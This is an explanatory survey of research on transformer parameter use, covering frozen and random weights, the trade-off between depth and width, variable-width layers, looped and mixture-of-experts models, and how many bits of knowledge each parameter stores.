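Memorisation tests directly measure how much each trainable parameter contributes. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random number from 1 to 512 to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers. Each answer takes 9 bits to specify, so the full list holds about 2.36 million bits. Their fully trained transformer of width 128 memorised 80.5% of the list, or 2.88 bits per parameter. The version with frozen inner weights memorised 4.5%, or 0.41 bits per trainable parameter. Each trainable parameter therefore stored seven times as many bits, on average, when the inner weights were trained too.

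The gap is similar for language models. On simple children's stories, a frozen model of width 512 with about 10 million trainable parameters had a loss of 2.64 nats. A fully trained model of width 32 had about the same loss with 0.7 million. Even in that small model, nearly all the parameters are in the embedding tables, and a two-layer version has only about 25,000 in its inner layers. Training those 25,000 evidently made up for embeddings that were 16 times narrower. The best fully trained models reached 1.35 nats.

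### Freezing part of each layer

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with one component frozen at random values. They froze the query and key weights in one version and the feed-forward layers in another. Query and key weights normally determine how much each position uses the others. In a third version, called MixiT, a fixed random table sets these amounts, so they are the same for every text.

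| | Fully trained | Queries and keys frozen | Feed-forward frozen | Random attention (MixiT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on FineWeb-edu (web text) | 3.05 | 3.16 | Not reported | 4.08 |
| Loss on Wikipedia articles | 2.78 | 3.07 | Not reported | 3.73 |
| Needle-in-a-haystack accuracy | 100% | 97.0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| Associations memorised | 100% | 69% | 19% | 67% |
| Trainable parameters, memorisation | 790,400 | 724,352 | 394,880 | 724,736 |
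| Bits per trainable parameter | 2.98 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 2.18 |

Freezing the queries and keys did surprisingly little harm on web text. The model can still learn where to direct its attention, because training changes the embeddings and other weights that determine what the frozen weights act on. Dong and colleagues found that it formed induction heads, which look up an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. MixiT can't do this because its attention ignores the content of the text, but it did as well as the fully trained model on decimal addition, parentheses and judging whether a review was positive, none of which requires this kind of lookup.

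The loss of 3.16 is 3.6% higher than the fully trained model's. On the scaling curve of Kaplan and colleagues, this corresponds to about 37% fewer parameters, although queries and keys make up only an eighth of the weights in each layer. This rough conversion suggests that these weights contribute more than their share of the parameters would imply. But the version with frozen queries and keys processed 24% more examples per second with the same settings, so the gap would be smaller at equal training time.

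In the memorisation test, freezing the queries and keys removed only about 8% of the trainable parameters but 31% of the memorised associations. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed half the trainable parameters and 81% of the associations. Dong and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers matter most for memory, which is true of the layers as a whole. For each frozen parameter, however, the model lost more by freezing the queries and keys (about 11 bits) than by freezing the feed-forward layers (about 5). Both losses could be underestimates, because the fully trained model had memorised the entire list and may have had capacity to spare. All four versions also used the same learning rate, which may not have suited them equally.

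Extra depth can make a random transformer worse. When Dong and colleagues trained only the embeddings, accuracy on decimal addition fell from 100% with two layers to 23.5% with eight. The representations of different tokens became more alike as they passed through the random layers, which left later layers less information to use. MixiT, which has random attention but trained feed-forward layers, stayed at 100% with up to 16 layers. Dong and colleagues attribute this to how they scale the random attention, but the comparison doesn't isolate the scaling because the feed-forward layers are also trained.

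Fixing attention harms performance much less if only some heads are fixed and their patterns come from training. Li, Tai and colleagues (*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, 2026) trained a language model with 124 million parameters normally for the first half of training. They then took the quarter of its heads whose attention varied least between texts and replaced each one's attention with its average pattern. By the end of training, perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, was 0.77% higher than in an ordinary model, an increase in loss of less than 0.01 nats. Fixing half the heads raised perplexity by 2.5%. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the increases were 0.51% and 2.0%.

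The rest of the network needs time to adapt. Fixing a quarter of the heads after training raised perplexity by 8.2%. Random patterns did worse than average ones at every replacement rate and time that Li and colleagues tested, though the difference was small when they replaced no more than a quarter of the heads. Choosing the heads at random nearly doubled the increase in perplexity. Some heads evidently do not need to respond to the text, but the network must be trained before they can be identified. Removing the same heads gave worse results than fixing them for an equal amount of training text, but better results for an equal training time, because the smaller model trained faster.

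### Random weights against pretrained weights

Frozen weights can be either pretrained or random without changing a network's architecture, total parameter count or trainable parameter count. If two networks differ only in this respect, any difference in performance must come from the values of the frozen weights.

Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, took six layers from the middle of Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model, and placed them between small trainable input and output layers. The tasks used strings of bits instead of text, so guessing gives an error of 50%. On copying, the pretrained layers got 18% of the bits wrong, while two random transformers of the same width got 28% and 31% wrong. On addition, the pretrained layers got 21% wrong and both random transformers got 38% wrong. On Rule 90, in which each new bit is the XOR of two neighbouring bits, the pretrained layers got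 25% wrong, while the random transformers were close to guessing, at 47% and 49%.

The gap was much larger in a simulated robot task of moving two cubes. With one frozen Gemma layer, the success rate averaged 60% when the layer was pretrained and about 1% when it had random weights. Two of the three pretrained runs did well, and the other failed completely. Parameter count still cannot explain the gap, because the layer was the same size in both cases.

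Pretraining may also reduce the number of parameters that need training for a new task. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks in which training adjusts a short list of numbers, and a fixed random map turns them into changes to all the weights. For a small pretrained language model, a list about 0.5% as long as the full list of weights was enough. Two small networks trained from scratch needed between 14% and 32%. The tasks and models also differed, so pretraining is only one possible reason for the gap.

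On brain recordings, pretraining often makes little difference. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares frozen pretrained models with copies that have random weights, on tasks involving sleep stages, emotions, imagined movements and brain responses to stimuli. The random copy did at least as well in 9 of 23 comparisons. Scores for two random copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a small advantage over a single random copy could easily be due to chance.

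In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) compared seven pretrained models with five randomly initialized copies of each. They froze all the models and trained four standard classifiers on their outputs, using up to 27 data sets per model. Over 183 comparisons, accuracy averaged 68.9% with pretrained weights and 66.4% with random weights. The pretrained version was better in 127 comparisons and worse in 53. After a correction for testing seven models, the advantage was statistically significant for only one.

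Size mattered even less than pretraining. The small, base and large versions of the MOMENT model scored 70.3%, 69.8% and 70.2% with pretrained weights, and 68.0%, 68.4% and 68.4% with random ones. On the 24 data sets that all methods completed, the best pretrained model scored 73.1%, while ROCKET, a much simpler method that classifies time series using random convolutional features, scored 75.4%. The comparison slightly favours ROCKET because each pretrained model's score is an average over four classifiers, some of which may have suited it poorly.

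## Depth against width in language models of fixed size

Even when training adjusts every weight in a transformer, its designer must divide a fixed number of parameters between depth and width. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that this choice hardly matters. They trained transformers with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, and found that among models with the same parameter count, the loss varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes.

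The parameter count is roughly 12 × layers × width², so doubling the layers at a fixed count divides the width by √2, making the model 29% narrower. For example, 24 layers of width 1,024 and 48 layers of width 724 both give about 302 million parameters.

The most striking comparison was between a model with 48 layers of width 1,600 and one with 6 layers of width 4,288. The shallow model's loss was within 3% of the deep one's. By the formula, the shallow model has 1.32 billion parameters and the deep one 1.47 billion, a difference that would account for less than 1% of extra loss. A 3% difference is still not negligible for a language model, because on the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, removing about a third of the parameters would raise the loss by the same amount.

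Their conclusion also depends on leaving the embedding tables out of the parameter count. When they included the tables, the loss seemed to depend strongly on the number of layers as well as on size. The tables grow with width, so they make up a larger share of a shallow, wide model. When they excluded the tables, models of different depths followed a single trend, except for those with fewer than two layers or with extreme shapes.

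Other researchers soon found that shape has more influence. According to *Gemstones* (2025), Levine and co-authors found that the best depth for large models grows with the logarithm of their width, and Henighan and co-authors found that the best ratio of width to depth depends on the kind of data.

### Trading feed-forward width for layers

*The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) compares three families of models, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters per model. Models in the same family have the same width (the length of the vector at each position) and differ only in the number of layers and the size of the feed-forward hidden layers. Each added layer adds 4 × width² attention weights, so the hidden layers must all shrink to keep the total fixed. In the largest family, they shrink from about 99,000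 units in the one-layer model to 2,816 in the 24-layer model.

Every model trained on about 131 billion tokens of web text. The table gives the perplexity on held-out text for some of the depths.

| Layers | 41 million | 134 million | 374 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.7 | 33.6 | 28.4 |
| 2 | 31.1 | 22.3 | 18.6 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 19.4 | 15.9 |
| 6 | 29.1 | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| 8 | | 18.3 | 14.9 |
| 12 | | 18.1 | 14.6 |
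| 16 | | 18.2 | 14.5 |
| 24 | | | 14.4 |
| 32 | | 19.2 | 14.7 |

The best depths in the three families were 5, 12 and 24 layers. A single layer gave 1.59, 1.86 and 1.99 times the best perplexity, so having too few layers hurt perplexity more as size increased.

A poor choice of depth can cancel the benefit of having many more parameters. The one-layer model with 374 million parameters did only about as well as the best model with 41 million, and the two-layer model with 374 million did about as well as the six-layer model with 134 million. But among models of reasonable depth, parameter count mattered more than depth. Going from 8 to 24 layers in the largest family lowered perplexity by 3%, whereas going from 134 to 374 million parameters at 12 layers lowered it by 19%.

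Perplexity rose again in the deepest models. Petty and colleagues link this to feed-forward networks that had become narrower than their input and so lost some of its information. In the 32-layer model with 134 million parameters, these networks had only 128 hidden units for inputs of 768 numbers. But narrowness may not be the only cause, because perplexity also rose slightly at 32 layers in the largest family, where the feed-forward networks still had 1,770 units for inputs of 1,024 numbers.

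In these families, the number of attention weights grows with depth. The one-layer model in the largest family has about 4 million, and the 24-layer model has about 101 million. Some of the improvement from the first few layers may therefore come from moving parameters out of a very large feed-forward network and into attention.

### New combinations of familiar words

Petty and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether depth improves compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. In COGS, one of their four tests, a model has to translate sentences into a formal notation. For example, "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in the training sentences, and the model then has to interpret a sentence in which it is the object. The researchers trained each language model for a further 10,000 steps on each task and tested it on new combinations.

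On COGS, accuracy in the largest family rose from 21.5% with one layer to 66.2% with two, 75.1% with six and 78.8% with 32. Depth affected accuracy on this test more than parameter count did. The seven-layer model with 41 million parameters scored 72.3%, almost the same as the four-layer model with 374 million. Results on another task, turning active sentences into passive ones, were far less regular. In the largest family, accuracy was 89.8% with four layers and 18.8% with six.

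Deeper models were also better at predicting text, which could have explained their higher scores. To separate the two effects, Petty and colleagues matched a fully trained shallow model with a checkpoint of each deeper model that had the same perplexity, then trained all of these on COGS. In the 134-million-parameter family, deeper models still generalised better, up to six layers. The deeper checkpoints had seen less text than the shallow model, so extra pretraining cannot account for their advantage.

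The same pattern appeared when they compared models at points in training where the losses were equal on the familiar kinds of sentence in COGS. Both comparisons used a single run per condition, but together they make it unlikely that depth helps only by improving general performance.

The benefit of depth was mostly limited to familiar words in new positions. Even deep models in the largest family failed systematically on new sentence structures, such as relative clauses nested more deeply than in the training examples. Petty and colleagues recommend using fewer layers than is typical, because layers run one after another and each adds to the running time. Halving the depth of the best model in the largest family, from 24 layers to 12, raised perplexity by only 1.4%.

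### From 16 to 64 layers

In *Loopback Transformer*, Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026) made the more usual trade, narrowing the whole model as they made it deeper. They trained ordinary transformers of five depths as a baseline for a design that reuses its layers. They kept the total parameter count within 5% of the 24-layer model's and trained all models of the same size on the same amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter.

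| Layers | 374 million: width | 374 million: loss | 778 million: width | 778 million: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,216 | 2.4218 | 1,856 | 2.2604 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 2.4198 | 1,536 | 2.2441 |
| 32 | 896 | 2.4395 | 1,344 | 2.2471 |
| 48 | 768 | 2.4544 | 1,088 | 2.2644 |
| 64 | 640 | 2.4958 | 960 | 2.2788 |

At both 374 million and 778 million parameters, 24 layers gave the lowest loss. With 64 layers, the loss was 0.076 nats higher at the smaller size and 0.035 nats higher at the larger. The deep models did worse even though more of their parameters were in the layers. At the smaller size, the 64-layer model had 325 million parameters outside the embedding tables, while the 16-layer model had 289 million.

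Poor tuning of the deep models is an unlikely explanation. At 374 million parameters, Ouyang and colleagues tried a lower and a higher learning rate for the 48- and 64-layer models in shorter runs, and both rates did worse than the one in the table. At 778 million, raising the rate by 50% changed the loss by less than 0.01 nats at each of the four depths they checked and did not change the ranking.

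A second run of the 24-layer model with 374 million parameters had a loss 0.006 nats higher than the first. That difference is larger than the 0.002-nat gap between 16 and 24 layers at that size, so the sweep doesn't show which of those two depths is better. The increase in loss at 64 layers, however, is much too large to be noise.

The penalty for extra depth is still smaller than the effect of scale. Going from 374 to 778 million parameters, with about twice as much training text, lowered the best loss by 0.176 nats. The penalty also varies with the design. For the design that reuses layers, loss rose by only 0.025 nats between 24 and 64 layers at the smaller size.

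### Two models near 7 billion parameters

*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) reports a larger penalty for extra depth in much larger models. A transformer with 32 layers of width 4,096 and 6.86 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.298 nats, while one with 64 layers of width 2,816 and 6.38 billion parameters reached 2.417. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, the difference in parameter count would explain only about 0.01 of the 0.12 nats.

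The training set-up is a more serious problem. Fahim and Karim used the same peak learning rate for every shape and size, which may not have suited the 64-layer model. They also used none of the methods that stabilise very deep transformers, and they acknowledge that these might reduce the penalty. They tested only two shapes at this size and ran each once. They used the same random seed for both, but networks of different shapes still start from different weights, so chance could still affect the comparison. The paper also gives a second pair of parameter counts for the two models, in which the deeper one is larger, at 7.08 billion against 6.92 billion.

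The sweeps at smaller sizes are more informative. At about 1 billion parameters, models with 12, 24 and 48 layers had losses within 1% of one another (2.847, 2.821 and 2.839). The loss then rose to 2.897 with 64 layers and 2.978 with 80. At about 3 billion, models with 16 to 40 layers differed by at most 0.034 nats, and the loss was 0.162 nats higher with 72 layers than with 40. Ouyang and colleagues found the same broad pattern, but going from 24 to 64 layers at 778 million parameters raised their loss by less than half of the 0.076 nats seen here at about 1 billion. The data and training budgets differed too, so poor tuning is only one possible reason for the gap.

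In one experiment, Fahim and Karim kept the width at 512 and added layers. The 24-layer transformer had a higher loss than the 16-layer one, 3.468 against 3.435, despite having 25% more parameters. Training must be the cause, because residual connections allow the deeper model to reproduce the shallower one exactly if eight of its layers output zero. Fahim and Karim suggest that gradients shrink on their way back to the early layers, which then learn too slowly.

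They advise designers never to use more layers than about 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the width. Their own results contradict this rule, which allows 19 layers at a width of 2,432. Their best model with 3 billion parameters has that width but 40 layers.

### How the best depth changes with size

Fahim and Karim also conclude that width should grow nearly three times as fast as depth. With ten times as many parameters, their exponents would give a model about 1.4 times as many layers, each 2.7 times as wide. The derivation does not support these figures because it assumes that depth carries no penalty of its own. Under that assumption, the loss depends on shape only through the product depth × width², so minimising the loss can determine the product but not how to divide it between depth and width.

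*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of shapes and reaches the opposite conclusion. The study trained 152 shapes at 12 parameter counts between 0.3 and 50 million, adjusting the feed-forward width so that parameter counts within each group matched to within 0.5%. The best depth grew as the 0.46 power of the parameter count. A model with ten times as many parameters would therefore do best with about 2.9 times as many layers, each 1.9 times as wide.

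The models in this study were tiny and processed text one byte at a time, with a context of only 256 bytes. They were also all trained with the same recipe, so the exponent may not hold for large language models. The best depth is hard to locate because the loss changes little around it. Petty and colleagues found that the best depth rose from 5 to 24 layers as the parameter count grew ninefold, but it stayed at 24 layers in both groups of models that Ouyang and colleagues trained.

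Sun and colleagues looked for a property that good shapes share. They measured how strongly each trained model's output responds to small changes in its input, using a matrix of average gradients like the one in the recursive feature machine. Among models of the same size with at least 10 million parameters, the less sensitive ones had lower test loss, and the correlation between sensitivity and loss was at least 0.95. At 1 and 1.6 million parameters, the correlation was slightly negative.

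Their explanation comes from linear regression, where the fitted noise that causes the double-descent peak raises the test error and the sensitivity by the same amount on average. Whether the same happens in transformers is uncertain. Sensitivity measured after training might result from a good shape without helping to lower the loss.

### Layers of unequal width

Most transformers have the same width in every layer. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) made some layers wider than others while keeping depth and parameter count fixed. At 500 million parameters, the best models had wide early and late layers and a narrow middle, although the researchers had expected wide middle layers to work best.

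A narrow layer in this design reads and updates only part of the list of numbers at each position and leaves the rest unchanged. The narrowest layer is three quarters of the way through the model and has 30% of the uniform model's width.

| Parameters | Uniform width: loss | Narrow middle: loss | Change in average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 3.452 | 3.430 | −10.0% |
| 500 million | 3.138 | 3.099 | −11.0% |
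| 1 billion | 2.926 | 2.890 | −10.5% |
| 2 billion | 2.751 | 2.726 | −10.9% |

Giving layers unequal widths while keeping the total parameter count fixed lowers their average width, because a layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width. Layers of widths 1,400 and 200 together have as many parameters as two layers of width 1,000, but their average width is 800. A smaller average width reduces the computation for attention and the memory the model needs while generating text.

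At 2 billion parameters, the uneven design lowers the loss by 0.9%, about as much as adding 13% more parameters would on Kaplan and colleagues' curve. From their own fitted curves, Wu and colleagues estimate that the uneven design could match the uniform 2-billion-parameter model with 22% less training computation. They chose the width profile using models of up to 1 billion parameters, so the largest pair in the table is a fair test of it. The profile also lowered the loss from 2.726 to 2.710 in a 3-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its feed-forward networks for each token.

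Part of the gain may come from the longer vector that the uneven model passes between layers, rather than from the order of its wide and narrow layers. This vector is longer than the uniform model's because it has to match the widest layer. An earlier study that varied only the feed-forward networks found that the middle layers should be larger, so the best arrangement of layer sizes depends on which part of the layer is varied.

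### Why each extra layer helps less

Petty and colleagues trained models of different depths, each with 374 million parameters. Going from one layer to two lowered the loss by 0.42 nats, and the next three doublings of depth lowered it by 0.16, 0.06 and 0.03. One proposed explanation is that most layers do nearly the same job, and adding more mainly averages out their errors.

Suppose each of L layers produces its own estimate of the same quantity, and the model averages them. The squared error of the average is then

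C + (A − C)/L,

where A is the mean squared error of a single layer and C is the average product of the errors of two different layers. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, derive this formula for a simplified transformer. Errors that all layers share make up C, and no amount of depth removes them. The rest falls as 1/L. With A = 1 and C = 0.2, the squared error is 0.4 for four layers, 0.3 for eight and 0.25 for 16.

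In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such averaging in real language models. They compared it with two other ways a model could use depth. In the compositional account, each layer builds more abstract features from those of the previous one. In the smooth account, the layers are small steps along a continuous path, so more layers follow the path more accurately.

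They measured how far each layer rotates the vector at a token's position. For 99.6% of tokens in Pythia-410m, an openly available model, the first and last layers rotated it by almost 90 degrees, while most middle layers made similar, much smaller changes. In deeper models of the same family, each middle layer made a smaller change, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. Successive changes also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which does not fit a smooth path.

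Liu and colleagues then fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, a set of language models of many sizes, with the formula

loss = a/width^α + b/depth^β + c/data^γ + constant.

The depth exponent β was 1.2 ± 0.3 and the width exponent α was 0.98 ± 0.08. The formula's average error was 0.4%. The doublings above, which come from other data, give a rough check on β. If the depth term fell as 1/depth, each doubling would gain half as much as the one before, but each gained about 0.4 times as much. An exponent of about 1.3 would produce that ratio, although the shrinking feed-forward networks probably also reduced the later gains.

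If α and β are both 1, this formula can also explain why shape seems to matter much more in some studies than in others. At a fixed parameter count, the sum of the width and depth terms is lowest when the width term is twice the depth term. Doubling the depth from there raises the sum by only 11%, and halving it raises the sum by 14%. The total loss changes by a smaller percentage because it includes more than these two terms. But if the best depth is 24 layers, using only one layer makes the sum about eight times as large. The best depth and width would both grow as the cube root of the parameter count, so a model with ten times as many parameters would do best with 2.2 times as many layers, each 2.2 times as wide.

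### Evidence that would contradict averaging

Liu and colleagues describe what they would expect to see if models used depth compositionally. Simple inputs would stop changing after a few layers, and complicated ones would keep changing. Models of different depths would have similar features in their early layers, and the deeper model's extra layers would add new ones. Strongly aligned changes in successive layers would instead point to a smooth path. In Pythia-410m, the only inputs that stopped changing early were usually the first tokens of documents.

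A depth exponent far from 1 would also be evidence against averaging, but an exponent near 1 does not prove it. Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks to imitate a teacher with 128 layers. When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, which makes its path smooth, the exponent was near 1 early in training and rose to 3 later. A language model that follows a smooth path but has not finished training could therefore have the same exponent as one that averages.

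The inverse law also depends on the task. In one experiment by Peng and colleagues, the model had to find the closest match to an input and copy its label. A single layer with ordinary attention solved this, so adding layers did not help. When the model had to average the labels of the two closest matches, the error above its floor fell roughly as 1/L. With linear attention, which cannot concentrate on a few relevant tokens, the error on the same task stopped falling after one or two layers. The layers of their simplified transformer are designed to act side by side, so the results show what averaging across layers would produce, but not that language models work this way.

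On COGS, deeper models generalised better than shallower ones with equal perplexity, up to six layers. If extra layers only averaged out random error, these models should have generalised equally well. The result suggests that at least the first few layers perform different functions.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, measured how well one attention head can replace another. Widening a 12-layer model from 768 to 1,152 raised this measure from 0.21 to 0.25. Deepening it to 18 layers barely changed the measure, but lowered the loss more per added parameter than widening did. However, deepening added only 43 million parameters while widening added 126 million, and smaller additions tend to lower the loss more per parameter. The measure compares heads within the same layer, so it does not test whether whole layers could replace one another.

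## Reused and rarely used parameters in language models

An ordinary transformer uses each of its inner parameters once per token, so its parameter count largely determines its computation per token. Looped transformers and mixture-of-experts models are exceptions. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, which adds depth and computation but no parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The others are not used for that token, so extra experts add parameters but very little computation.

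The table shows the difference for layers of width 640, which have 12 × 640² = 4.9 million parameters each. The looped model runs two ordinary layers, then a block of four layers four times, then two more ordinary layers. The mixture-of-experts model has eight experts in every layer and uses one of them per token.

| Design | Layers executed | Parameters stored | Parameter uses per token |
|---|---|---|---|
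| Ordinary | 20 | 98 million | 98 million |
| Looped | 20 | 40 million | 102 million |
| Mixture of experts | 20 | 557 million | 98 million |

These counts leave out the embedding tables and the routers. The looped model's computation is slightly higher because a small extra layer feeds the original input back in before each loop. All three models have the same depth and nearly the same computation, but their parameter counts differ by a factor of up to 14.

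### What a repeated layer is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much a model loses when repeated layers replace separate ones. They trained 116 models with 1, 2, 4 or 8 loops at six levels of training compute. Every model ran 20 layers per token. The looped models had two ordinary layers at each end and a repeated block of 8, 4 or 2 layers in between, so more loops meant fewer stored parameters. At each level of compute, they tried several widths and trained the wider models on less text.

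They fitted all the results with one formula,

loss = E + A/(N₁ + r^φ · N₂)^α + B/D^β.

Here N₁ is the number of parameters used once, N₂ the number in the repeated block, r the number of loops and D the number of training tokens. Using a block r times counts as having r^φ separate blocks. The best fit was φ = 0.46 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.53), so four uses of a block are equivalent to about 1.9 separate blocks, and eight uses to about 2.6.

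The looped model in the table has 19.7 million single-use parameters and 20.5 million in the repeated block. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.89, it should reach the same loss as an ordinary model with 19.7 + 1.89 × 20.5 = 58 million parameters trained on the same text. The ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation has 98 million parameters.

If φ were 0, running a block again would add nothing, so at a given amount of training text the loss would depend only on the number of stored parameters, and the looped model would be worth 40 million parameters. If φ were 1, a repeated layer would be as good as a new one, so the loss would depend on the layers executed, and the model would be worth 102 million. The measured value, 58 million, is about 30% of the way from 40 million to 102 million. Fixing φ at 0 left 1.4% of the variation in the losses unexplained, compared with 4.5% when φ was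 fixed at 1 and 0.3% when it was 0.46. Stored parameters therefore predicted the loss better than executed layers did, though neither was enough alone.

The loss differences are fairly small. At the largest of the six compute levels, the best models had losses of 2.311 nats without looping and 2.340, 2.362 and 2.403 nats with two, four and eight loops, respectively. Four loops therefore raised the loss by 2.2%. The gap did not close with scale, as the loss was still 0.061 nats higher with four loops in a pair of runs with about 20 times as much compute. Repeating part of the experiment with 18 and 24 executed layers gave almost the same exponent.

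The exponent depends on how the loops work. Schwethelm and colleagues raised it to 0.65 with hyperconnections, which pass two parallel copies of the model's internal state from loop to loop and learn how to mix them. They did not add hyperconnections to the ordinary model, which might also have improved. A common shortcut that computes gradients for only the later half of the loops lowered the exponent to 0.38. It still reduced the loss, because the computation it saved allowed training on about 30% more text. A lower loss at equal compute therefore does not prove that the loops themselves work better.

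Looping looks more attractive when memory is the constraint. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites a result from the Parcae project in which a looped model with 770 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 1.3 billion on the same data. The looped model needs extra computation, so it could still do worse than an ordinary model at equal compute.

### Different effects on knowledge and reasoning

A single loss figure does not show the large differences between tasks. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared looped and ordinary models on 22 tests. The table gives percentage scores for variants of a 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on about 400 billion tokens. "Recall" means answering factual questions from memory, and "reading" means answering from a supplied passage.

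| Layers stored | Layers executed | Held-out loss | Recall | Reading | Word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.29 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 2.2 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 24 | 2.12 | 15.1 | 23.7 | 3.4 | 33.8 |
| 12 | 12 | 2.01 | 17.3 | 25.3 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| 12, all looped twice | 24 | 2.07 | 15.3 | 25.6 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| 12, middle four looped four times | 24 | 2.05 | 17.0 | 27.3 | 6.9 | 39.9 |
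| 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 18.6 | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |

With only four stored layers, looping improved every score and doubled the simple reasoning score. With 12 stored layers, looping still improved simple reasoning by 4 to 6 points, but recall fell slightly and the held-out loss rose, even though the looped models did twice as much computation. Kapl and colleagues used training settings chosen for the ordinary model, so better tuning might have helped the looped ones.

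Among the models that execute 24 layers, the ordinary model, with 24 separate layers, had the lowest loss and the best recall and reading scores. The looped models with 12 stored layers beat it only on simple reasoning, meaning copying words and tracking variables, as in "a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b, c=?". On arithmetic word problems, however, the ordinary model scored 13.6% and the best looped model 6.9%.

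A model can get some of the benefit of looping without sharing weights. Kapl and colleagues also trained a 24-layer model by starting with fewer layers, repeatedly duplicating those in the middle and then letting the copies change independently. It scored 48.0% on simple reasoning, 18.2% on word problems and 19.1% on recall, using about 80% of the ordinary model's training compute. The ordinary model has the same architecture and parameter count, so the 13-point gain in simple reasoning must come from how the model was grown.

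### Two bits of knowledge per parameter

Looped models probably trail on recall because stored facts take up parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many parameters facts need. They trained transformers on invented biographies in which each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer were random, so a model could know them only by memorising them. The number of possible values determines how much information each attribute carries. A birth date, with 67,200 possible values, carries 16 bits, and the five attributes together carry about 47 bits.

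When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, so one person's five attributes take up roughly 23 parameters. Storage per parameter was nearly the same in deep and shallow models, wide and narrow ones, and even transformers without feed-forward layers. For facts that a model has seen often enough, parameter count therefore matters much more than architecture.

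Training conditions can change capacity per parameter far more than architecture does. When each fact appeared 100 times in training, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter, and some architectures stored 1.3 times as much as others. When useless text made up seven eighths of the training tokens, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced that factor to 2.

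Looping does not increase this capacity. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced the Ouro family of looped models, repeated the biography test on models with 1 to 40 million parameters. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether their layers ran once or four times. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) still cites both results as the current state of knowledge.

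Capacity is not always 2 bits per parameter, however. Morris and co-authors measured about 3.6 bits per parameter on random sequences, and the small trained transformer that Zhong and Andreas tested stored 2.9. The figure also depends on which parameters one counts. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a given number of random facts perfectly. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, the model needed 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table.

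Those facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 152 bits for each of the 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table. The table has a row for each of the 16,640 entities in the facts, and it held 99% of all the parameters. Including it gives about 2.2 bits per parameter. For data sets of at least 1,560 facts, Basareh and colleagues found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, counting all parameters, which is close to the original figure.

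In their depth experiments, which used a fixed width of 8, adding layers raised the number of facts a model could memorise, but less than proportionally. Models with two or more layers also used much more of the training budget before they succeeded, so longer training might have revealed a higher capacity. According to Basareh and colleagues, Kajitsuka and Sato proved that memorising N facts takes only about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the 2-bit figure describes what training achieves rather than what a transformer could represent.

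In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) looked for the same relation in released language models by asking 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, questions about mostly obscure facts. The score rose in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of its variation. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did not recall significantly more than older ones of the same size. Small models have meanwhile become much better at reasoning tests, so improvements in design and training seem to reduce the number of parameters needed for skills but not the number needed for facts.

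The fit probably looks better than it should, because Li removed any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This filtering favours a steady rise in accuracy with size. The fit also can't estimate an individual model's size well, since its 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in each direction.

Tests of recall on ordinary text do not follow the capacity rule exactly. If only stored parameters mattered for knowledge, the exponent φ for factual questions would be 0. Schwethelm and colleagues measured 0.58, higher than their 0.46 for overall loss. Kapl and colleagues' four-layer model also recalled more facts when it looped. One likely reason is that these models saw most facts too rarely to fill their capacity. Extra computation can then help a model learn and retrieve facts, even though it cannot raise its capacity.

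*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) reports results consistent with the capacity tests. Looping improved mathematical reasoning but did little for commonsense questions that depend on knowledge of the world. Adding parameters in the form of trainable memory banks narrowed the gap on those questions.

### Why repetition helps with several steps

The clearest gains from looping are on an arithmetic task called Mano. The model receives an expression such as "+ * a b c" and must give (a × b) + c, modulo 23, without writing intermediate results. Guessing is right about 4% of the time. The Ouro study tested models on expressions with 24 operations, either running their layers once or looping them for a total of 12 layer executions.

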